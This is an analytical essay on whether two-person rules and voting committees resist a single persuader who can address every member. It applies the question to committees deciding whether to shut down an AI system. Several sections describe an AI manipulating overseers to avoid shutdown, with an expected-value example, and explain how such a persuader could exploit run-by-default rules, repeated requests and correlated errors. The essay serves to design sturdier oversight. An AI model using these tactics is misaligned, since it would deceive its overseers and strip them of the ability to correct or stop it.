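# Whether two-person rules and committees hold against a persuader who can address every member

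## What two-person rules and committees protect against

A two-person rule is a security procedure that requires at least two authorized people to take part in a dangerous or valuable act. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, banks to payments, and technology companies to changes in their computer systems. Committees that vote extend the idea to larger groups. These arrangements are meant to keep one disloyal, mistaken or coerced person from doing great harm. It is less clear what they achieve when a single persuasive source can speak to everyone in the group, as happens whenever people must decide about an AI system that can talk to all of them.

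The best-known example is the crew of a launch control centre for Minuteman, the United States' land-based nuclear missile. Only the president can order a launch. The order reaches two officers underground as a coded message, and they compare the code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. Each then puts a launch key into their own console. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the officers had to turn their keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles could launch only after a second "vote" came from another launch control centre or an airborne command post.

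Other crews can also stop a launch. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), at least two launch control centres must normally monitor every missile in a squadron and be able to block its launch. A launch command from only one centre starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the others time to notice and cancel the command. One officer of a crew may sleep on duty, but never while the container with the authentication codes is unlocked.

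The U.S. Air Force calls its two-person rule the two-person concept. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual could not perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a weapon. Its *DAFI 91-101* (2020) has the more modest aim to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. Both texts are about a lone individual and treat the second person as a competent observer. Each team member must be able to recognize a wrong step promptly and must act at once to stop it. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. The National Park Service's *Preserving Two ICBM Facilities* shows the red stencil still on the wall at Delta-09, a Minuteman silo that is now a museum exhibit: "no lone zone two man concept mandatory". Governments have also used the idea between themselves. In 1963 Canada accepted American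 warheads for its Bomarc missiles under dual-key control, so that neither country could fire them alone.

The equivalent in computing is multi-party authorization, which allows an action only if a set number of authorized people approve it. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, offers this to customers for sensitive operations. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, M of a team's N approvers must agree, a request expires after 24 hours, and silence counts as a rejection. Changes to the team also need the team's approval.

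Banks call their two-person rule dual approval or dual control. In First Citizens' *Dual Approval*, a US bank's guide to its online service, one party creates a transaction and a second reviews and approves it. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, guidance from the US regulator of credit unions, describes larger institutions that split the work among an initiator, an approver and a reconciler, while a small one may use a board member as the approver. NextGen Financial Services Report's *An Enhanced Standard of Commercial Reasonableness for Security Procedures* (2021) covers a court case in which a customer refused BancorpSouth's offer of dual control. The bank required such customers to sign a waiver acknowledging that a single user could then both create and authorize payments.

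### The rogue, the mistaken and the coerced

Requiring more than one person protects against a rogue individual because accomplices are hard to find. A would-be thief has to reveal the plan to a colleague, who may report it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states that malicious collusion between two or more authorized people is much less likely than misconduct by one. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder still. The managers of the root key that secures the internet's naming system bring in outsiders. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* states that people directly affiliated with the organizations that run the system cannot serve as representatives.

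In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Many authorities and airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, although the German airlines had dropped the procedure by 2017.

A second person helps prevent mistakes for a different reason. Whatever made one person misread a dial or mistype an account number has usually not happened to the other. In a guide to building secure systems, Google engineers list preventing mistakes as the first benefit of requiring a second person, ahead of deterring bad actors.

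Coercion is unusual because the person under threat may be both loyal and competent. NIST's catalogue has a provision on high-risk users that covers both people who intend harm and people "through whom adversaries will cause harm". A two-person rule protects against a threatened officer in the same way as it does against a stolen password, because in both cases an outsider controls one approval and still lacks the other. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes controls on the company's own production systems that limit what any employee can do alone, whether the employee is malicious, an intruder has taken over their account, or somebody granted the access by accident.

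The engineers at Google say that review by a second person makes an attack harder, because the attacker must either compromise at least one more person or construct a change that passes the review. An attacker who takes the second route needs no hold over the reviewer, who approves the change honestly because it looks right.

### The multiplication and what it assumes

A simple calculation explains much of people's trust in these rules. Suppose that each of two people wrongly approves a harmful act one time in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve it one time in ten thousand (1/100 × 1/100). If ten people must all approve, the figure falls to one in a hundred billion billion, which is not credible for a real committee.

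Multiplying the members' chances of failure is valid only if whatever misleads one member does not affect the others. Strictly, the second factor should be the chance that the second person fails *given that the first has failed*. If the failures are independent, the first does not change that chance. This is often nearly true of separate lapses of attention.

A two-person rule can fail badly even in ordinary computing. Google's engineers write that approvers in a large organization tend to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into them all. One intruder could then give both approvals from two accounts. For very risky operations, the engineers recommend a further confirmation on a different kind of device, a hardened phone. They also warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, and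 that requiring approval has little value if approvers can't refuse.

The launch crew has a similar gap, higher in the chain of command. Its officers can check that an order is authentic, but not that the person who gave it is sane. Major Harold Hering asked how he could know, and the Air Force discharged him for asking. If a genuine president gave a disastrous order, it would pass both officers' checks and both would turn their keys. The second officer protects against the first, but hardly at all against a fault in the orders they both receive.

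A persuader, meaning a single person or system that can address every member and wants one particular outcome, is in a position rather like that president's, but without the authority. How much a second member helps depends on whether the one-in-a-hundred figure describes people or occasions. If one person in a hundred would fall for a given false argument, two members chosen separately will both fall for it one time in ten thousand, and the rule works as intended even though both have heard the same argument. But if on one occasion in a hundred the persuader finds a false case good enough to convince any competent person, both members are misled together, even though every lock, key and password works perfectly. The joint rate then stays at one in a hundred, and a tenth member would not lower it.

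Real groups presumably lie between these extremes, with members who err together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

### Deciding whether an AI system keeps running

Suppose three people decide whether an AI system stays on. Each is a *member*, someone whose approval counts. If two must approve, they work under a 2-of-3 rule. In general, a *k-of-n rule* requires k approvals from n members, and unanimity is n-of-n. The *default outcome* is what happens without the required approvals. A *misled member* votes for the outcome the persuader wants, although it is wrong. A *joint failure* occurs when enough members are misled at once for the wrong outcome to pass.

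Familiar two-person rules mostly govern acts where waiting is the safe choice, such as launching a missile or transferring money. With a shutdown, waiting can be the dangerous choice, so the default needs care. If an AI system keeps running until two members both approve a shutdown, a persuader needs to mislead only one of them to block it, and requiring the second approval has made the persuader's task easier. If the system stops unless both approve its continued operation, the persuader has to win over both. On the related problem of delay, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public safety calls for an immediate response.

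The standard argument for why the system would have a stake in the vote comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). It concerns an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value by some fixed measure of its goals. For almost any such measure, the agent can achieve more if it keeps operating, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. *Corrigibility* lists ways it could do this, including disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, and "psychologically manipulating the programmers into not pressing the button".

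An example with invented numbers illustrates their proof. Suppose the agent values continued operation at 100 and shutdown at 0, and the programmers press the button half the time if it behaves normally. Its expected value is 50. Manipulation takes some effort, which lowers the value of continued operation to 95, but it also reduces the chance of a press to one in ten. The expected value rises to 0.9 × 95, or 85.5. With these figures, manipulation has the higher expected value until the agent values shutdown at 88.75.

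Raising the value an agent places on shutdown far enough reverses its incentive, so that it gains by getting itself switched off. Soares and colleagues note that it might then do harm on purpose so that people press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends building systems whose goal is to be shut down and argues that this problem is not so serious. Either way, a committee cannot assume it knows which outcome the persuader is seeking.

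The proof is about an idealized maximizer and does not show whether any particular AI system has such a motive. Not every attempt to change the members' minds is manipulation. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends extra effort on making a new subsystem safe, which helps convince its programmers that the agent itself is safe. If the agent is safe, members who refuse to listen are making a mistake. They also argue that simply penalizing deception does not solve the problem, because the agent still has reason to look for ways to influence beliefs that don't count as deception under the definition used.

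A member forced to turn a key at gunpoint still knows that the act is wrong, and may stall, signal to a colleague or report it afterwards. A member who has been persuaded sees nothing wrong to report, follows the procedure and would defend the vote if asked. Air Force teams must be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure, but a misled member who approves in good faith is authorized and follows the authorized procedure.

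Threats and persuasive messages also differ in how much effort each additional target takes. Threatening a second officer takes about as much effort as threatening the first, and it adds to the risk of exposure. A system that has written one persuasive message can send it to the whole committee with almost no extra effort, though experiments are needed to show how often such messages succeed.

Better security around the vote does not help when the real approver holds a false belief. For example, AWS (2026) now has approvers confirm each vote with a six-digit code from their email, which they must enter within ten minutes. This is a sensible measure against impersonation, because an administrator can no longer reset a colleague's credentials and vote in that person's name.

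Launch officers have one advantage over a shutdown committee. Their task is to compare two codes, and no argument can change whether the codes match. A shutdown committee has to judge an AI system's behaviour, perhaps from logs and explanations that the system helped to produce, and questioning the system is a natural part of the job. The committee could make the decision more mechanical by writing down the conditions for shutdown in advance, but those would cover only the cases its members had thought of.

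## Correlated error: why further approvals can add little

A small example with invented numbers shows how much protection a committee loses when its members tend to err together.

Suppose an AI system should be shut down, and it will keep running only if all five members of a committee approve. The system argues for staying on. Half the time its case is strong and misleads each member with probability 0.9. The rest of the time its case is weak and misleads each member with probability 0.1. Overall, each member is misled half the time. If the members' errors were independent, all five would be misled together 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). But the strong case misleads all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and the weak one almost never does, so the committee wrongly approves 29.5% of the time, more than nine times as often.

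### Condorcet's jury theorem

Much of the formal case for trusting groups goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet stated in 1785. It concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be correct than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being correct approaches certainty as it grows.

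Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers three voters who are each right two times in three. The chance that exactly two of them are right is 12/27, and the chance that all three are right is 8/27. The majority is therefore right 20 times in 27, compared with 18 in 27 for a single voter.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, use Condorcet's jury theorem to calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time would reach the correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987. No real electorate is that reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that something is wrong with the theorem's premises, mainly the assumption that votes are independent.

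Two good judges can make independent errors and still agree on most questions, because both are usually right. Independent errors are therefore different from disagreement, though the two are easy to confuse.

### What a common cause does

Keeping members apart does not make their errors independent. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't stop other influences from reaching several voters at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat as examples.

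Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers late in 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. The advisers would still tend to err together, because they all rely on the same public data, which may make the banks look healthier than they are, and on the same theoretical assumptions for interpreting them. If one adviser wrongly predicts growth, that is a reason to suspect the data and to expect the next adviser to make the same mistake.

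The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle in 1956 that when things occur together more often than chance would allow, and none of them affects the others, they have a common cause. Once you hold that cause fixed, the correlation disappears. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, prove a version of this for groups. If no member's opinion influences another's, the opinions are independent *given* all the causes the members share.

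In the example, the shared cause is the strength of the persuader's case. For a case of given strength, the members err independently, each with probability 0.9 if the case is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Their errors are correlated overall because nobody knows which kind of case the committee is facing, so one member's error is evidence that the case is strong. Before anyone votes, the case is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the first member falls for it, the odds that it is strong rise to nine to one, and the second member's chance of falling for it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

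The correct calculation multiplies these updated chances, which are roughly 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90 for the five members. Their product is the 29.5% given above. The first member halves the persuader's chance of success. By the time four members have approved, the case is almost certainly strong, and the fifth member lowers the remaining chance by only a tenth.

### Members who follow the same leader

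In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong modelled one kind of common cause as an opinion leader. In the model as restated in *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024), each voter follows the leader's choice with some fixed probability and otherwise follows their own judgment. The leader need not be a voter, or even a person. In a network of sensors, it could be extreme weather.

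The strong-case, weak-case example is mathematically equivalent to an opinion-leader model. Suppose the leader is wrong half the time, and each member copies the leader 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. Each member's chance of being wrong is 0.9 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) when the leader is wrong and 0.1 when the leader is right. Five such members would all be wrong together 29.5% of the time, as before. A committee that is sometimes misled by a persuasive argument and one that mostly copies a leader can therefore have identical records.

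Karge and colleagues show that large groups still reach the right answer by vote as long as the probability that a member copies the leader stays below a threshold, which depends on how good the members are by themselves. Applied to a choice between two options, their formula gives a threshold of one in six for members who would be right 60% of the time unaided, and four in nine for members who would be right 90% of the time. The result holds however bad the leader is, so it covers a persuader who is always wrong on purpose. This is reassuring for large groups of competent people whom the persuader can only slightly sway. It is much less reassuring for a committee of five, because the guarantee depends on having enough members for chance errors to cancel out.

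Voters can follow a leader and still err independently. Estlund constructs a case in which a leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each are right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. Both voters are right in 36% of cases, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so their errors are independent. He also shows that this kind of deference can make the voters, and therefore the group, more accurate.

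The example proves that such groups are possible, but only because two opposite correlations cancel exactly. When Estlund's leader is wrong, the two voters are always both right or both wrong. When the leader is right, they tend to make their mistakes on different occasions, just enough to offset the correlation in the first case. There is no obvious reason to expect this in a real committee.

Estlund himself finds that independence fails under what he calls blind partial deference, as when someone votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times in ten but is no better than chance at picking which seven. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time, this reader is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Deference at that level is compatible with independent errors only if the reader is right at least 70% of the time, which requires some skill at telling when the newspaper is wrong.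 A committee member who listens to an AI system is in the same position. Listening doesn't harm the committee's independence if the member can tell good advice from bad, but a persuader tries to defeat that ability.

Krishna Ladha took a more general approach in a series of papers that began in 1992, describing voters by the correlations between pairs of them. He showed that shared information typically correlates votes even when the voters do not influence one another. He also proved that Condorcet's conclusion still holds if the average correlation over all pairs is low enough. On this view, a group whose votes are somewhat correlated still reaches the truth, but needs more members to do so.

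### What more members converge on

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, describe a case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and no juror can think how it got there unless its owner was there too. Adding jurors would not help, because they would see the same misleading evidence.

In Condorcet's model, every juror receives a separate clue to the truth. In Dietrich and List's model, the jurors share a single body of evidence, and the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to match the evidence's ideal reading, which is the verdict a perfect interpreter would draw from it. The chance might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is sparse or ambiguous.

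The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence. One juror may take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, another may take it as a sign of guilt, and a third may not notice it. These differences average out in a large jury, so the majority becomes more likely to agree with the ideal reading of the evidence as the jury grows. But even the ideal reading is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the jury's chance of a correct verdict approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

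When members judge the same evidence independently, adding members protects against lapses of attention and eccentric readings, but not against evidence that would mislead a careful reader. The hair in Dietrich and List's example arrived by accident, and the chance that evidence misleads by accident may be small. When a persuader selects or writes the evidence, that chance depends on what the persuader can produce.

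*Independent Opinions?* contains a theorem that fits the running example almost exactly. Dietrich and Spiekermann divide problems into easy ones, on which each member is right with some probability above one half, and hard ones, on which each member is wrong with that same probability. As the group grows, its chance of a correct majority approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. If the two kinds are equally common, as when a committee faces strong and weak cases equally often, that chance stays at one half whatever the size of the group.

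Ladha's finding that large groups can reach the truth despite correlated errors is compatible with Dietrich and List's finding that they can fall short, because the two differ in how bad the worst cases are. Suppose the strong case misled each member with a chance of 0.4 instead of 0.9. The members' errors would still be correlated, because they would all do worse against strong cases than against weak ones. But most members would see through even a strong case, so the majority in a large enough group would nearly always be right. Adding members does not help when a case would mislead more than half the people who might hear it.

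The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recurring dilemma in this literature. Condorcet's two conditions are that members judge independently and that they are more often right than wrong. Each is plausible under some description of the problem, but the two are almost never plausible under the same one. Independence is believable only if we hold fixed everything the members have in common, including the evidence. But some bodies of evidence are misleading, so once the evidence is fixed, it is no longer believable that the members are more often right than wrong.

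### The square of the average plus the variance

The jury theorems are mostly about majorities in large groups. When two people must both approve, a short formula gives the exact amount by which a common cause of error raises the chance that both wrongly approve.

Let *m* be the chance that a particular case misleads a member. It is high for some cases and low for others. Take two members who are alike, in the sense that any given case has the same chance of misleading each. For one particular case their errors are independent, so the case misleads both with a chance of *m* × *m*. Over many cases, the chance of misleading both is the average of *m*². The variance of a quantity is, by definition, the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that definition gives:

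**chance of misleading both = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m***

Simple multiplication gives only the square of the average. The variance is what it leaves out. In the example *m* is either 0.9 or 0.1, and both are 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. The chance of misleading both members is 0.25 + 0.16, or 41%. A variance cannot be negative, so two like members can never do better than independent ones. (For members who differ, a covariance takes the place of the variance, and this can be negative if the cases that mislead one tend to leave the other unmoved.)

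The formula comes from software engineering. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make critical programs, such as those for flight control, more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. They already used duplicate hardware this way, and multiplied the parts' failure rates to estimate the chance that all would fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why it is unsafe to do the same for programs. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked, for each possible input, what proportion would write a program that fails on it. Two programs drawn at random from this population fail independently only if that proportion is the same for practically every input.

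They compare this to tossing two coins. Suppose each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected from separate fair coins. This happens even though the coins do not influence each other and each toss is random once the condition is set.

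Rare errors are therefore not necessarily independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a hypothetical set of programs that have an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, with every program working correctly on about 99% of inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. When failures cluster on difficult inputs, in the pattern Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to expect, reaching the same reliability takes seventeen programs. They also show that adding programs can make a wrong majority more likely, as happens on an input that 60% of programmers would get wrong.

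Correlated error similarly weakens the committee in the running example. All members must approve, and the table gives the chance that the persuader misleads every one of them.

| Members | Independent errors, 0.5 each | Strong case half the time | Strong case every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | 34.9% |
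| 20 | 0.0001% | 6.1% | 12.2% |

With strong and weak cases equally common, the committee would need 27 members to match the protection that five independent ones would give.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Eckhardt and Lee had little data and had to assume how failures cluster. Knight and Leveson tested for independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew the programs were meant to be independent and had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.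 They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Given how often each program failed, this would have happened on about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, when independent failures would have led to less than one such test on average. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

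Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Having different teachers did not help much, since the shared faults analysed so far all appeared at both universities. Experience did not help much either. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of system, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

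One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. Another is that testing catches the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If so, testing may make each program more reliable while making the remaining errors more alike. Popov and Littlewood examine that trade-off in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. Something similar could happen to a committee whose training removes its members' individual slips but not the misconceptions they share.

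Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that having competent people work separately does not guarantee that their errors will be independent, even when nobody has designed the tests to trip them up, as was the case with the radar tests. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they studied and did not claim that using several versions is useless. Their experiment also did not directly measure how often people fall for the same false argument.

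### What a single correlation leaves out

The usual single-number measure of a committee's weakness is the correlation between two members' errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members always err together. If the members are alike, ρ equals the variance of *m* divided by the product of its mean and one minus its mean. In the example, that is 0.16 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.64.

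From this, statisticians calculate an effective number of independent members, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For the committee of five, it is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.64), or about 1.4. Adding members can never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.6. People could easily read too much into these figures when judging the committee.

The effective number measures how much the share of misled members varies. Among five independent members, the share would usually be near a half. In the example, it swings between nearly all and nearly none, varying about as much as it would among 1.4 independent members. This measure is useful for an opinion poll or an average of estimates.

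The effective number of members can't be used to calculate the chance that all five go wrong. Doing so would give 0.5 to the power 1.4, or 38%, when the true figure is 29.5%. The discrepancy becomes serious in larger committees. Going from five members to twenty raises the effective number only from 1.4 to 1.5, yet it cuts the chance of a unanimous error from 29.5% to 6.1%.

In other situations, an estimate based on the same correlation is too optimistic. Suppose a persuader has an irresistible case 32% of the time, a hopeless one 32% of the time, and otherwise a case with a 50% chance of misleading each member. The average is still 0.5, the correlation is still 0.64, and two members would still both go wrong 41% of the time. With twenty members, however, the persuader succeeds 32% of the time instead of 6.1%, and adding more members would not lower that figure. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for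 a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together. A record of how often pairs of members err together would look the same for both persuaders.

### When the persuader chooses the case

All these averages depend on which cases the committee sees. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, in the proportions in which users supply them. This is reasonable for radar echoes but not for a persuader, who has no reason to present a weak case when a strong one is available.

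If the system in the example can tell its cases apart and always uses the strong one, it misleads all five members 59% of the time, twice the earlier figure. Yet every case is now equally strong, so the variance and the correlation between the members' errors are both zero, and one member's error no longer helps predict the next member's. The effective number of members is five, and the committee looks ideal by these measures. A low correlation is reassuring only if the individual error rate is also low, and only if both figures come from the kind of case the persuader would actually use.

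Ordinary testing is unlikely to supply such cases. Suppose that one in a hundred of the cases the committee's designers test is strong and the rest are weak. They would find that each member goes wrong about 11% of the time and that all five go wrong together only 0.6% of the time. Against a persuader who has found a strong case, all five would still go wrong together 59% of the time, about a hundred times as often. The designers' 0.6% would be correct for their mix of cases, and would already account for the correlation because they observed the whole committee at once. They might also miss the problem entirely, since a run of 100 test cases would include no strong case more than a third of the time.

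The better test is to look for the most misleading case one can find and measure how often it succeeds. If five members must all approve, a case that misleads 70% of people gets through 17% of the time, and one that misleads 99% gets through 95% of the time. The measured rate is a lower limit on the risk, because nobody can be sure of having found the strongest case and a more capable persuader may find a more misleading one.

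Additional members still help. Against the strong case, the chance of misleading all five members is 59%, well below the 90% chance of misleading one member who decides alone. The members see the same case, but they may differ in what they remember, how closely they read and how well they slept. As long as each has some chance of resisting for reasons of their own, and one refusal is enough to stop the system, every further member lowers the persuader's chance of success. But if each member lowers it by a tenth, it would take 33 members to reach the 3.1% that simple multiplication gave for five.

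## Voting rules and defaults: how many members must be won over

So far the AI system in the example has kept running only if all five members approved. Suppose the organization keeps the same five members but requires all of them to approve a *shutdown* instead. It could truthfully describe either rule as requiring five approvals, but under the new rule the persuader needs to win over only one member. If the members' errors are independent, the persuader's chance of success rises from 3.1% to 96.9%, although no member has become easier to mislead.

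If an act needs k approvals from n members, a persuader who wants the act must win over k of them, and one who wants to prevent it must win over n − k + 1. In a five-member committee that decides by simple majority, both numbers are three.

The table applies this to the same example, in which the persuader misleads each member half the time overall. When everybody votes, the first two columns describe the same threshold in two ways.

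| Approvals needed to continue | Approvals needed to shut down | Members the persuader must win | Independent errors | Strong case half the time | Strong case every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 18.8% | 46.0% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 81.3% | 54.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 96.9% | 70.5% | over 99.9% |

Correlation between members' errors helps the persuader in the top two rows and hurts it in the bottom two. The persuader misleads two and a half members on average either way. If the errors are independent, it usually misleads two or three. If strong and weak cases alternate, it misleads two or three only 8% of the time, and otherwise misleads almost everybody or almost nobody. A persuader who needs all five members benefits because they tend to be misled on the same occasions. A persuader who needs only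 one does worse, because with a strong case it usually wins four members it doesn't need, and with a weak case it usually wins nobody.

The choice of threshold therefore matters less when members err together. Moving from the bottom row to the top lowers the persuader's chance of success by 94 percentage points if errors are independent, but by only 41 if they are correlated. Changing the threshold is still the easiest improvement available, since it requires no new members and no better judgment from current ones.

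### Members who do not vote

On a five-member committee, a rule that requires all five members to approve continued operation has the same threshold as one that lets any single member order a shutdown. But if a member is asleep, on holiday or undecided, the first rule stops the system, while the second lets it run until someone orders a shutdown.

If the system runs by default, a persuader does not have to convince anyone that the system is safe. It can suggest waiting for tomorrow's data, or say that there is no need to wake the others. Many of the people with the power to stop the system may also not be paying attention. If two of the five are on duty and the rest know nothing of the problem, the persuader has to win over only those two. In the correlated example, it succeeds 41% of the time, compared with 29.5% when all five are paying attention.

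A default of stopping must include an expiry date. If five people approve a system once and the approval lasts forever, the system then runs by default. Regular renewal prevents this and also means the persuader must win every renewal. If it has to get the same case past the same five people twice, and their individual lapses are fresh each time, its chance of success falls from 29.5% to 17.4%, the same as if ten members voted once.

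### Asking again

A committee is more likely to wrongly approve a proposal if a persuader can bring it back after each refusal. A committee of five independent members wrongly approves 3.1% of the time. Over 20 independent votes, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − (1 − 0.031)²⁰, or about 47%. Keeping that chance at or below 3.1% would take ten members.

Real votes on the same question are not independent, because the same people hear much the same case and remember what they decided. How much this matters depends on what changes between votes. In the correlated example, the persuader's chance stays at 29.5% if the members repeat their first answers. If the case stays the same but the members' lapses of attention vary from vote to vote, the chance rises to 50% over 20 votes, because a strong case will eventually win over all five in the same vote and a weak one almost never will.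 If every vote brings a new case with an even chance of being strong, the chance reaches 99.9%.

A persuader can learn from each refusal which argument failed and who objected, so its later arguments may be better than its first. Members also get tired, and new members replace old ones. But people who have already refused may be harder to persuade, and repeated requests can arouse suspicion. It is hard to say in general which effect is stronger.

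The right to reopen a decision should therefore depend on which way the decision went. A committee loses little by letting any member reopen a decision to continue. Reopening a decision to stop is more dangerous, so it seems sensible to require new evidence from a source other than the system and to count the attempts.

### The price of unanimity

Suppose instead that the system is safe and each member independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly objecting. If all five members must approve for the system to keep running, the committee shuts it down 41% of the time. Under majority vote, the committee does so less than 1% of the time. If there are ten members and all must approve, the system is shut down 65% of the time.

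Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken stop does. Pausing a training run loses time and money, while switching off a system that helps to run a hospital could injure people. An organization that keeps stopping good systems will also be tempted to relax its rule, and a persuader can make an honest argument for doing so.

Requiring unanimity can also increase the errors it is meant to prevent. The calculations so far assume *sincere voting*, in which each member votes for what they believe is best. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer considered jurors who vote *strategically*, as if their own vote decided the outcome. They found that such jurors can convict more innocent people under unanimity than under majority rule.

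Suppose five jurors are trying a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror has a private clue that is right four times in five, and each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. One juror's clue points to innocence. Under unanimity, her vote makes a difference only if the other four vote to convict. If they are following their own clues, there are then four clues for guilt and one for innocence, which makes the odds of guilt 64 to one, so she should ignore her own clue and vote to convict.

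The other jurors can reason in the same way, so honest voting by clue is not stable. Always voting to convict is not stable either, because the others' votes would then carry no information and a juror with a clue of innocence should follow it. In the stable result, jurors with a clue of guilt always vote to convict, and those with a clue of innocence do so 56% of the time. At that rate, four votes to convict exactly cancel one clue of innocence.

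This jury convicts an innocent defendant 11.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the same five jurors voting by majority. It also acquits 37% of guilty defendants. Enlarging the jury raises the rate of wrongful conviction, which is 13.9% with twelve strategic jurors and approaches 15.7% as the jury grows. If the original five jurors voted sincerely, they would convict an innocent defendant only 0.03% of the time.

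A doubtful member of a shutdown committee might similarly reason that if four colleagues think the system is safe, they are probably right. This inference is much weaker against a persuader than in the jury model. If the four colleagues approved because of one message they all heard, their approvals together count as about one clue, and the odds that the system is safe are even instead of 64 to one.

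In one of several challenges by economists to the result, Peter Coughlan pointed out in 2000 that jurors usually talk before they vote. If the five jurors want the same thing and reveal their clues truthfully, they will convict whenever at least three clues point to guilt, and they will be wrong 5.8% of the time whatever the formal voting rule. This depends on members having their own clues to pool, and a committee that learned everything from the persuader has few.

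John Duggan and César Martinelli (2001) replaced the two possible clues with a range from weak to strong. They found that under unanimity, the chance of a mistake stays above zero in very large juries only if there is a limit to how strongly a clue can point to innocence. Without that limit, some juror in a large enough jury will hold evidence of innocence so strong that it outweighs any number of colleagues assumed to be voting guilty. The equivalent on a shutdown committee would be a member who has seen the system falsify a log.

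The theory has had mixed success in the laboratory. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000) gave volunteers an equivalent task and found that many did vote against their own clue under unanimity. But the groups made fewer errors equivalent to wrongful conviction under unanimity than under majority rule. People do not vote as consistently as the model assumes, and under unanimity one stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction. The danger Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe justifies telling an organization's members to vote on their own doubts, but it is a weak reason for giving up vetoes.

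### When the persuader supplies the evidence

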